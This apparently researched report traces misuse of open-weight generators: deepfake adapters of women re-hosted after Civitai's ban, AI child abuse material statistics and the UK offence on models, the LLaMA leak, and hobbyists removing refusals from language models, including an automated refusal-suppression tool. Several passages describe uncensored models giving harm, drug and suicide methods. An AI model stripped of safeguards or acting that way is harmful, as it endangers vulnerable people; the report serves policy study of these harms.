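Hugging Face did not answer questions from 404 Media, which found nothing in the company's content policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Such models can have other uses. For example, people might use the two copies that imitated Vladimir Putin to mock him. But the vast majority of the copies imitated female celebrities.

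A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that dozens of models on the site had file names that made their pornographic purpose clear. One was for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face spokesperson Brigitte Tousignant replied that the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report it. She did not say whether the company was looking for these models itself.

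Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed. The company removed some of the models but did not ban the accounts that had uploaded them. A few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the archive, and one account's profile mentioned the project. Banning these accounts could have removed many models at once, although the account owners could have opened new ones.

Hugging Face also had a way to look for copies with disguised names. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a string of characters computed from the file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names. Wagner and Cetinic's list included the hashes of the deleted models. A host could compare these with the hashes of its own files and find every unaltered copy without waiting for a journalist to report it.

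### A teaching thread on 4chan

Medeiros and colleagues examined how people find image-making tools and learn to use them, in a study that appeared at the CCS computer security conference in November 2026. Their main source was a 4chan community devoted to sexual AI images of real people. The community kept a single discussion going by opening a new thread whenever the last one filled up, about five times a day. The researchers collected 813 threads from 9 June to 21 November 2025. These contained 282,154 comments, 119,418 of them with pictures or videos, which the researchers did not view.

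Two researchers each labelled the same 400 comments by hand, and a third settled any disagreements that remained after discussion. The labels covered the action in each comment, the role that action fitted, the tools mentioned, and whether the comment concerned a minor or a private individual. A comment could have several labels. The researchers then trained software on these examples to label actions and roles in the remaining comments, and used keywords to find tools and signs of harm.

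They checked the results on 200 other comments with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the software's labels that were correct, and R is the share of the correct labels that it found. A perfect score is 1. The software scored 0.92 for tools, 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions. Most of its errors were missed labels, so the counts are probably too low, especially for actions.

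More than four-fifths of the comments were conversation, such as discussion or praise for someone's pictures. About 29% came from "genners", who post images they have generated, and 3,659 comments, or 1.3%, came from "educators", who share tools and answer requests for help. The roles were assigned to comments, so one anonymous person could appear in all of them.

About 12% of comments mentioned a tool or another resource, most often an adapter. Three-quarters of requests for resources were for tools that let people make images themselves. Members also preferred such tools. Almost 90% of reactions to shared adapters were positive, while 30% of reactions to links for commercial undressing products were negative. Some members also relied on hosted models, and they mentioned Grok slightly more often than Stable Diffusion.

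Each new thread linked to the same written guides. The researchers found that these guides explained how to train adapters and linked to 156 adapters that imitated 141 celebrities, all of them women. That was far fewer adapters than Civitai had deleted. Many of the guides had gone offline by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

The instructions may matter more than the adapters, because an adapter imitates one person, while someone who has learned to train adapters can imitate anyone whose photographs they can get. When one member asked how to make sexual images of people they knew, another, who claimed to have made adapters of every girl they knew, recommended following the usual guide with photographs of the chosen woman instead of a celebrity.

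The researchers found 17,702 requests from members who wanted someone else to make an image for them, and counted only 62 (0.4%) as fulfilled. The true rate is probably higher, because the software had to recognise both the request and the answer, and would miss a picture posted without a direct reply to the request. But if requests were fulfilled anywhere near this rarely, members had a good reason to learn to make the images themselves or pay for an undressing app.

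Requests for tools and guides got some kind of response more often, 55% of the time. On MrDeepFakes, 80.6% of questions received a reply. The two studies measured this differently, but 4chan was probably a worse place to learn, partly because it deletes old threads. An answer lasts only if someone saves it or adds it to a guide.

Some established members also said they saved "more extreme" images for private encrypted groups, and some believed US law did not cover sharing there. The keyword search flagged 4,153 comments in the public threads as referring to minors. Most of these placed adult celebrities in underage scenarios or concerned people around the age of majority. The researchers reported the thread to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

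### How much the teachers mattered

To find out whether teaching produced new image-makers, the researchers followed individual users over time. More than 95% of comments were anonymous, so they could follow only the 391 users who had chosen a name, and who had written 12,069 comments in total. Of these users, 172 posted generated images, and 71 of the 172 had first appeared in another role, nearly always as participants in the conversation. Forty of the 71 (56.3%) had interacted with an educator before posting their first image. One user asked for a guide to labelling training pictures, received it, thanked the educator and later posted a first image.

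In these 40 cases, contact with an educator came before the first image, but this does not show that the teaching caused it. Medeiros and colleagues do not report how many of the 219 named users who never posted an image had also interacted with an educator. If about 123 had, the rate would be 56% in both groups, and contact with an educator would be unrelated to becoming a maker. If only 20 had, the two would be strongly associated.

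Even a strong association could have other explanations. People who comment often are more likely to encounter an educator and have more occasions to post an image. Someone who has already decided to make images is likely to ask for help. In that case, the educator may have helped them succeed but did not recruit them. A user's first image under a name may not be their first, since they could have posted anonymously for months.

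The researchers suggest that 56.3% may be a lower bound, because they could not count people who were already posting images when the data began. Counting them would raise the number of transitions above 71, but the percentage could rise or fall depending on how many of them had received help. The named users may also be unrepresentative. Ten of them wrote about two-thirds of all comments by named users, while anonymous users wrote 90% of the comments that taught people.

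Teaching probably helps this capability spread, since requests for technical help were also the main activity on r/deepfakes and MrDeepFakes. No one knows how many people would have given up without a teacher. Medeiros and colleagues propose targeting teachers because they write so few of the comments, and point out that the Take It Down Act does not make them liable. Any guides that others had saved would remain after the teachers were removed. A law against teaching would also have to distinguish guides to abusing people from ordinary tutorials, because the method for training an adapter is the same whatever it depicts.

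### Referral links on Reddit

The researchers also collected 78,308 posts and comments from six subreddits about sexual AI images over the same 165 days. Many concerned fictional characters, and the software that identified roles on 4chan did not work on these longer and more varied texts, so the researchers compiled a list of 54 commercial undressing apps from posts they had read and searched for their names. They found 3,683 posts and comments (4.7% of the total) that mentioned at least one. They checked 400 of these by hand and found that 399 were correct matches, but the search would have missed any app that was not on the list.

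Two-thirds of the mentions included a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits. One post advertising an undressing bot attracted more than 380 replies with such links, and the researchers suspect that automated accounts wrote some of them. Few people built a following this way, and the ten users who posted the most links received an average of only 21 replies each over the whole period. Only one of the 3,683 posts and comments mentioned consent.

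In October 2025, the most frequently mentioned app changed its terms to let it end rewards and revoke users' credits. Mentions of the app fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that providers can disrupt this kind of promotion. The episode is good evidence that people advertised the app to earn credits, but not that fewer people used undressing apps, and some users had already moved to alternatives.

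### The rise in July and August

On 4chan, mentions of tools and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban may have moved sharing to the thread. But their data begin on 9 June, 18 days after Civitai announced the ban, so they can't show whether mentions were lower before it.

The June figure also covers only 22 days, while July's covers all 31, so July's total would be 41% higher even at the same daily rate. A mention also doesn't mean that anyone shared a file. In the 400 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, they recorded 132 cases of someone only naming a resource and 31 of someone linking to one.

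Restrictions on Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai, are another possible cause, and they came closer in time to the rise. Many Civitai creators had moved their models there, according to 404 Media (2025). In July, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment processors, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. If this sent people to 4chan, the rise would still be displacement, but Civitai's ban would have caused it only indirectly.

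A post by one member is better evidence of displacement. In July, while downloading an adapter of a celebrity, this person wrote that members had had to make new ones privately since Civitai's ban. The person also reported being unable to find adapters for two other women. So at least some people were using the thread to replace what Civitai had removed, though they did not always succeed.

The weekly counts by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cover the months before and after the ban. On one pornography site, posts labelled "celebrities" averaged about 65 a week below the researchers' estimate, as one might expect if celebrity adapters had become scarcer. The difference was not statistically significant. The counts also can't separate the ban's effect from the effects of the House vote on the Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepFakes, both of which came less than four weeks before it.

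### Surviving files and harder searches

The ban arguably failed because the files survived. Thousands were publicly available again within two months, many more were on private computers, and people who knew how to train adapters could make new ones. Maiberg expected the ban to slow makers of NCII only briefly.

The ban can also be called a success because the models became harder to find. Any visitor to Civitai could previously search for a celebrity's name, but after the ban people had to know about the archivists' website or a place like the 4chan thread. 404 Media found copies of only about one in ten of the deleted models. The models' creators also lost the audience and tips that Civitai had given them.

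These two readings are mostly about different people. Committed users lost some models and some time, but the archivists' website restored much of Civitai's search function. People outside these communities, probably the larger group, lost the obvious place to look. A curious visitor who would not have trained an adapter might still have downloaded one there. The ban therefore probably reduced casual use, though by mid-2025 some of those people could have turned to an undressing app instead.

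404 Media did not report how often people downloaded the copies on Hugging Face, which would help show how large the effect was. If people downloaded them about as often as they had the originals on Civitai, the generic names and the separate website would have been little obstacle.

Payment processors were effective against Civitai. 404 Media had been reporting on the abuse of its models since 2023, but the company banned the models only after it could no longer take card payments. Processors have less power over the re-uploads and teaching threads that followed, because the archivists and 4chan teachers gave away their files and advice.

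## Offenders' use of hobbyist image tools to make child abuse material

Most of the hobbyists who built tools around Stable Diffusion had no connection to child abuse, but offenders could also use the tools. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds online child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, began recording AI-generated cases in May 2023, nine months after the model's release.

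AI-generated abuse material can harm real children. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it often shows children the offender knows or victims of earlier abuse. Offenders also use it for grooming and blackmail. The volume of this material could make it harder for investigators to identify children in photographs of real abuse.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe modified open-weight generators as the most common tools for making child abuse material. That can't be confirmed from the Internet Watch Foundation's published totals, which give the number of images its analysts find but not which models made them.

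### What the IWF counted

IWF analysts assess each picture against UK law, which treats a computer-made image like a photograph if it "appears to be a photograph". Such an image is legally a pseudo-photograph. A less realistic picture, such as a drawing, can still be illegal under a separate law on "prohibited images". So when the IWF calls an AI image realistic, it means the image falls under the same law as a photograph.

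The charity's first large study, published in October 2023, was a month-long investigation of a single forum used by offenders. Munoz Aroca (2023) summarised the results in *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge*. Analysts assessed 11,108 AI images and confirmed that 2,978 (27%) showed child sexual abuse and broke UK law. Of these, 2,562 (86%) were realistic enough to count as real.

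The 27% can't be generalized to AI images elsewhere, because the forum was for offenders. The second percentage is more informative because it shows how good the tools already were about a year after Stable Diffusion came out. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) warned that even trained analysts would have difficulty telling the most convincing images from photographs.

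The IWF's routine work produced much smaller numbers in 2023. It found illegal AI images at 51 web addresses, and those at 42 looked real, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. This count left out the forum study and measured something different, since one address can hold a single picture or a large collection.

By October 2024, analysts were finding more AI-generated child sexual abuse material on publicly accessible parts of the internet, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* (2024). The number of reports containing realistic AI material rose 154%, from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But the number of realistic images and videos rose only 14%, to 8,029, according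 to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026).

Both increases can be right. A 14% rise to 8,029 items in 2025 implies about 7,040 in 2024. If the reports and the items cover the same material, the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. That would mean analysts found AI material in many more places, but less in each on average.

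The total also obscures a shift from still images to video. According to the UK government, the IWF counted 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies a count of 13 in 2024. If nearly all the videos were realistic, the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under UK law.

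The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that creators sometimes generate large sets of pictures of the same child. Finding or missing a few of these sets could change a year's total considerably, so the fall in still images doesn't show that production fell. Because one child can appear in many images, the totals also don't measure how many children are depicted.

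AI material was still a tiny part of the charity's caseload. Of the 311,610 reports of child sexual abuse material it confirmed in 2025, 491 (about 0.16%) included realistic AI material. The true share is probably higher, because analysts may have mistaken some AI images for photographs.

The most recent figures come from Report Remove, a UK service for young people. It received 420 reports from children in the first half of 2026 about sexual images they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have come from undressing apps or ordinary photo editing, and reports may also have risen because more children learned about the service. The rise is worrying, but it can't be attributed to open-weight models or even to AI alone.

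### Hosted services and home computers

A company that hosts an image generator can see what its users type and upload. US law requires online services that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The company may therefore report a user who uploaded an illegal picture, even if its safeguards stopped the generator from producing anything.

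Attempts like this are good evidence of demand, as are the requests involving minors that AI Forensics recorded on Hugging Face, but an attempt can fail to produce any images.

No company monitors a model that someone runs at home. A person who makes a thousand illegal images on a private computer will not appear in NCMEC's figures unless someone shares the images and an online service notices, or the images come to the authorities' attention in another way, such as a police search. A person who uploads one illegal picture to a hosted service may appear in the figures even if the service refuses to edit it.

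Even then, a service that finds one of the images may not realise that AI made it, and could report it as an ordinary photograph. If the service does recognise the image as AI-generated, it may not know which model was used. NCMEC's figures are therefore bound to undercount material made with local models, by an unknown amount.

The figures can also rise for reasons unrelated to offending. A company that starts checking uploads will file more reports even if its users' behavior doesn't change. A company may also report abuse images found in its training data, which nobody used a model to generate. A large number of reports about hosted services is therefore not evidence that offenders prefer them to open-weight models.

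The most direct evidence about open-weight models is the altered models themselves. The UK government says offenders adapt ordinary models to produce abuse images and sell the results to other offenders at a significant profit. The IWF found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse.

That page shows that offenders were sharing models of particular people, as hobbyists had done with celebrities on Civitai, though a single page can't show how common such models are. A model is in one way worse for victims than a picture, because its owner can keep making new images after the IWF has removed the old ones.

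The IWF's 2026 announcement also reported a Savanta poll in which 82% of UK adults said the government should ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. A government could require this of companies that host models or plan to release new ones, but the requirement would not change the weights that offenders already have.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Offenders could misuse Stable Diffusion partly because of its training data. Its developers trained it using LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to online images and their captions. LAION, a non-profit, had compiled the list, and Stability AI helped to pay for it.

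David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported the results that December. The study found at least 1,008 such images, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*. That minimum is about one in every five million images in the dataset.

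LAION distributed links rather than the pictures themselves, so developers had to download the pictures to train a model. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". LAION's leaders had discussed this possibility in public chats on the organisation's Discord server.

So few images probably gave Stable Diffusion little of its ability to produce abuse material, since it could also combine ordinary pictures of children with adult content, as Stability AI's founder had acknowledged. Deleting the known abuse images would spare victims having their pictures copied again, but filtering out adult content, as the company did for version 2, addresses the problem more directly.

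LAION took its datasets offline after the study and planned to finish a safety review in the second half of January 2024, but it did not publish a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, until that August. It had removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse material. The cleaned version helped developers who had not yet trained a model, but other people already had copies of the old dataset, and the cleanup did not change models already trained on it.

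Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group wanted people who had built their own training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have an intermediary clean them. The group also wanted all legitimate sites to remove an older version of Stable Diffusion. Thiel said platforms could stop offering versions for download, particularly those that people often used to make abusive images and that had no safeguards against it.

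Hosts did not follow this advice consistently. People were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in large numbers about two years after its release. Most of those downloads were probably for legitimate purposes, and removing the model would have inconvenienced many people. But removal would also have made newcomers more likely to start with a later model, whose developers had at least tried to filter its training data.

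### The UK offence covering models

UK law already banned making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images, including those generated by AI, but the models altered to generate them were legal. Someone caught with such a model but no images had therefore not broken the laws on images.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence for England and Wales that covers the tool itself. It applies to anyone who chooses to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them, and to anyone who possesses, supplies or offers to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a complete model, an adapter or a website that runs one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the tool to make an image.

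The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The Act contains no general exemption for them, but a developer should not be liable as long as nobody made or adapted the model to produce child abuse material. The offence would not cover a general-purpose model just because offenders could misuse it.

A model's purpose may be hard to prove from its weights alone, but its name, its description or messages between buyer and seller might reveal it. Testing the model could also help, though the tester would have to possess it. The Act has a defence for people who are investigating crime, and ministers can authorise other organisations to hold such models for testing.

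Redistributors who repackage other people's models in bulk could also be liable. They have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what a model was for and had no cause to suspect it, but people who make or adapt a model cannot use this defence. Someone who received a model without asking for it has a defence against a possession charge if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

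Model hubs get more protection, because a hub does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. This gives hubs a strong reason to act on reports but little reason to search for illegal files themselves. They could easily find models already known to the authorities by comparing file hashes, as they could have done with the models Civitai deleted.

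The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also extends an existing ban on possessing advice about sexually abusing children to cover advice about creating child sexual abuse images. It makes running or moderating an online service with intent to facilitate child sexual abuse an offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Together with section 72, these provisions cover adapting models, redistributing them and teaching others to use them, which hobbyist communities do lawfully for other purposes.

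Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own versions of the offence on models, also with a maximum sentence of five years. The Scottish version covers only tools for making photographs or images that look like photographs, while the versions for the rest of the UK also cover tools for making less realistic prohibited images.

None of the three versions took effect when the Act became law in April 2026, or when other provisions started automatically two months later. The Act leaves the start date to the UK government for England and Wales, to Scottish ministers for Scotland, and to Northern Ireland's Department of Justice for Northern Ireland. On 25 August, the official online text still marked all three as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

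The Act bans undressing tools under a separate offence. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives the police guidance on that offence.

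## The LLaMA leak and language models with refusals removed, 2023–2026

For about half a year after Stable Diffusion came out, hobbyists could run a good image generator at home but had no language model to match it. Willison (2023) wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that none of the dozens of open language models was at once useful, easy to run on his own hardware and open enough to tinker with. OpenAI and a few other companies kept the best models on their own servers. Hobbyists got a comparable model in March 2023, when Meta's LLaMA leaked.

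### The leak through 4chan

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3, a model 13 times as large, on most tests. Researchers in universities, industry, government and civil society could apply for the weights, and Meta decided each case. The licence prohibited commercial use.

About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, and it spread quickly across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another instead of from a central server, so Meta had no single copy to remove. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a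 major technology company's proprietary AI model.

Meta did not deny the leak. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said it still thought the process balanced responsibility and openness. It also sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all" because most of the public still could not easily use the model, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly argued that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors would not. Researchers at Stanford, for example, had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow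 instructions but held back the weights of their version, Alpaca, while they talked to Meta. The article still concluded that making such models widely available would do more good than harm.

### From research servers to laptops

Hobbyists soon made LLaMA much easier to use. On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, released the first version of llama.cpp to run LLaMA on a MacBook. Quantisation to 4 bits shrank the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 GB. Willison ran the smaller one on his laptop that night and the larger one the next morning. He had expected to wait years for this, because a model like GPT-3 normally needed several graphics cards costing more than $8,000 each.

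Over the next three days, other people got the smallest model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, and on a Pixel 6 phone. Both were too slow to be of much use. The Raspberry Pi took about ten seconds to produce each token (a word or part of one) and the phone took 26, so a 100-token answer would have taken about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 on the phone. But an ordinary laptop could already run the model at a practical speed.

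Gerganov's program was not designed for abuse, but it made language models more accessible to hobbyists, roughly as FakeApp had done for face-swapping. Willison was delighted by it but expected harms including spam, automated romance scams, disinformation and radicalisation. Running a model at home removed the "thin layer of defence" that he thought companies' controls had provided.

### The senators' letter to Meta

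In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2023) that June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have expected LLaMA to spread and seemed to have released it without any meaningful assessment of the risks. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needs money, while LLaMA complied.

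The senators accepted that access to a full model allows research and testing that are harder with a closed one, that outsiders can help find and fix its weaknesses, and that open models could stop a few companies from dominating the field. They did not oppose open models in general, but their main objection was that a released model "will always be available to bad actors".

They had little evidence that anyone had yet seriously misused LLaMA. They mentioned people using it to write Tinder profiles and messages, and Stanford taking down its public demo of Alpaca after the model gave false and troubling answers. They acknowledged that the full extent of the abuse "remains to be seen".

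VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described Meta as increasing its commitment to open-source AI. In July 2023, about four months after the leak gave hobbyists access to the original LLaMA, Meta released Llama 2 under a fairly permissive licence. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, suggests that this is one reason why Llama became the most common basis for uncensored models.

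### The first uncensored models and the case for them

LLaMA readily wrote the scam note because Meta had done little to make it refuse. Other developers later turned it into chatbots by fine-tuning it on sample questions and answers. Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* that the answers typically came from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some of them were refusals, so the chatbots learned to refuse too. The hobbyists who made the first uncensored versions of LLaMA were therefore mostly removing refusals learned from ChatGPT.

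Eric Hartford was one of the best-known hobbyists removing refusals from language models. He had been a software engineer at Microsoft until it laid him off, according to Thompson's (2023) New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech*. ChatGPT dazzled him, but he grew frustrated when it refused to answer on ethical grounds. In May 2023 he released a retrained version of WizardLM, a chatbot based on LLaMA, that refused much less often.

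Some of his reasons were practical. A novelist may need help writing characters who torture and murder people, but many chatbots would not write such scenes. They also refused erotic role-play, which he considered a legitimate use. He thought curiosity was legitimate too, and wrote that wanting to know how to build a bomb is completely different from building one.

He also argued from ownership, comparing the model to his toaster, his car and his knife. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote. His fourth argument was that every religious, political or other group should be able to have a model that follows its own values. ChatGPT's values seemed to him to be those of American popular culture, with a progressive slant, and he thought a group building its own model would need to start from one without OpenAI's values already trained in.

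Hartford called it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public services to resist dangerous questions. He told 404 Media, in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI*, that whoever runs a service should set its limits, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each choose their own.

This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility when an organisation runs a chatbot for other people. It is less reassuring when someone runs a model at home, because that person is both the provider and user and does not have to set any limits. For private use, Hartford's case rests on the argument from ownership and his view that people are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are for what they do with a knife.

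### Objections and a divided project

The people Thompson interviewed were more worried. Researchers who track misinformation feared that unmoderated chatbots would produce much more of it, and other experts warned of hateful writing and descriptions of child sexual abuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the concern "completely legitimate" but did not think the remedy was obvious in a society that values free speech.

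Journalists who tested Hartford's models found some remaining limits. His version of WizardLM refused to tell The New York Times how to build a bomb, but it suggested several ways to harm people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. When 404 Media asked one of his later models about suicide, the model first gave a warning and a helpline number, then described methods after the reporter insisted. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also invested in Civitai, paid for the computing power to train that model. Hartford said the firm had no control over the project.

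Hartford answered that "the information is already in the base model". If so, his versions gave people no new knowledge, which matters when judging the marginal risk, but they made existing knowledge easier to get because someone could ask a question and receive a direct answer. Hartford also asked GPT-4 to rebut his essay and published its response, which stressed the risk of misuse. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he judged his own argument to be stronger "and, of course, correct", though he allowed that both sides had some validity.

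Volunteers released the chatbot Open Assistant in April 2023, after about 13,500 people had helped to build it over five months. Some of the project's leaders wanted moderation, while some volunteers thought the model should have no limits. The project developed a safety system, but in early tests it blocked answers to legitimate questions, and the leaders were still refining it that summer.

Yannic Kilcher, who co-founded Open Assistant, expected some people to misuse it but thought the benefits were greater. He told Thompson that fake news does harm only when it is distributed, so social media companies should be the ones to stop it. Nobody would care, he said, if he had 10,000 fake articles on his hard drive. This is a fair argument about propaganda, which needs an audience, but it does not work for instructions on hurting someone, which can do harm without anyone publishing them.

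### Counting the models and their copies

Retraining a model took computing power and some skill, but later research made it possible to suppress refusals without retraining. In late 2025, a hobbyist released a program that automated the work.

In a report published in September 2026, 10a Labs counted uncensored models that people had put on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 17,727 candidates by searching for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and going through everything from 15 prolific producers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates into categories and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Most of the rest were original uncensored models (3,471) or compressed copies of them (8,164), but they also included 547 blends of several models and 178 sets of training data.

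The original models came from many producers, about 61% of whom published only one. Three redistributors made 52% of the copies. The largest, with 36%, took requests from users and had automated much of the work. The second, with 11%, chose models whose names or descriptions advertised that they were uncensored. The third, with 4%, converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, apparently without seeking out uncensored ones.

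One popular producer also raises the average of 2.4 copies per original. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of that producer's 192 models, or more than nine for each. Without them, the average would be about 1.9.

10a Labs concludes that acting against a few redistributors would reduce availability more than removing the originals would. The numbers, though limited, support this, but converting a model is easy to automate, so other accounts could probably take over. The second-largest redistributor's profile and its 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the count. 10a Labs says the material survives in copies elsewhere but does not say how many, which would have helped test its conclusion.

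### The effect of the automated tool

People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The program accounted for none of the originals in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. Its share was still 54% in early 2026.

The sudden change is strong evidence that the program mattered. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), which tracked similar models until September 2025, adds to that evidence because it found growth slowing shortly before the program came out. But the program probably did not cause the whole increase. If it produced 54% of the 338 models a month, people made the other 155 or so by other means, which is still well above the old average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the program, since a fifth of all originals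 carried no information about how they were made. But without the program, some of its users would have made the same models with older methods.

The program also brought in new people, and more of them kept publishing. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Just under half of the program's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, said in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do work that had once required a senior data scientist.

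The program's developer defended it much as Hartford had defended his models three years earlier. The developer told NPR that criminals use AI models because the models are tools, and objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. The developer was working to keep the program available in case hubs like Hugging Face removed the models made with it. Schwartz and others named legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating possible terrorist attacks for the police.

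### Why applications grew before the models did

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used an uncensored model, recommended one or set one as the default. Chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool multiplied the supply of models, so a shortage of models can't have been holding developers back.

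10a Labs thinks ease of installation was more important. The growth coincided with the maturing of a service that lets people download and start a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned this service, while only 14% mentioned downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. A single family of models powered 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the service offering it by default. Hugging Face had thousands of other models, but they were harder to set up.

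This fits the earlier history of FakeApp, but it is an inference from timing. Open-weight models were improving in 2025, and AI coding assistants were making all kinds of programs quicker to write. The popular service also made ordinary models easier to install. 10a Labs does not report a comparison with applications built on ordinary models, which would show whether the uncensored ones had grown unusually fast.

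The number of applications is a poor measure of how many people used them. Together they had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, so many of the applications were probably personal experiments.

### How far to trust the totals

10a Labs had GPT-5 classify the models once and did not check the results against human judgments, so it can't say how many ordinary models GPT-5 wrongly counted as uncensored or how many uncensored ones it missed. The totals are also counts of repositories, and may include the same weights more than once.

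Other gaps make the totals too low. The search did not cover private collections, direct downloads or other hubs, including Chinese ones. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off results for some common Chinese, Japanese and Korean terms. Omitting Chinese hubs could be significant, because models based on Chinese originals rose from 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have since made up about half.

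Two academic studies from 2025 also counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, and their totals look quite different from 10a Labs' 3,471.

| Study | Period | What the total includes | Total | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals and compressed copies | 11,635 | Not tested |
| Sokhansanj | Up to 9 September 2025 | Repositories that matched keywords, including copies | 8,608 | 80.0% by altered models, 19.2% by unaltered ones |
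| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | Altered models, copies, and models that never had safeguards | 11,598 | 69.3% by uncensored models, 23.1% by others |

Most of the difference disappears once 10a Labs' copies are included. About three-quarters of the models Lin and colleagues identified were compressed copies too. But the near match between 11,635 and 11,598 is a coincidence, because the two studies cover different periods and define an uncensored model differently.

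10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, while Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including general-purpose models that had never had them. They started with 1,218 models known to be uncensored and traced which other models were derived from them or trained on the same data. If someone had fine-tuned an uncensored model on toxic text, for example, the result was probably uncensored as well. This method can find models with innocent names that a keyword search would miss.

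The broader definition greatly increases the download figures. The most popular "uncensored" model in the study, with almost 20 million downloads, is a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of all downloads, and several of them are also general-purpose models that nobody had altered to remove refusals. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for uncensored models.

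Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay" in models' names, tags and descriptions, so his results could include role-play models that still had their safeguards. He recorded 43.1 million downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model. As with Civitai's download counts, neither figure shows how many people downloaded the models.

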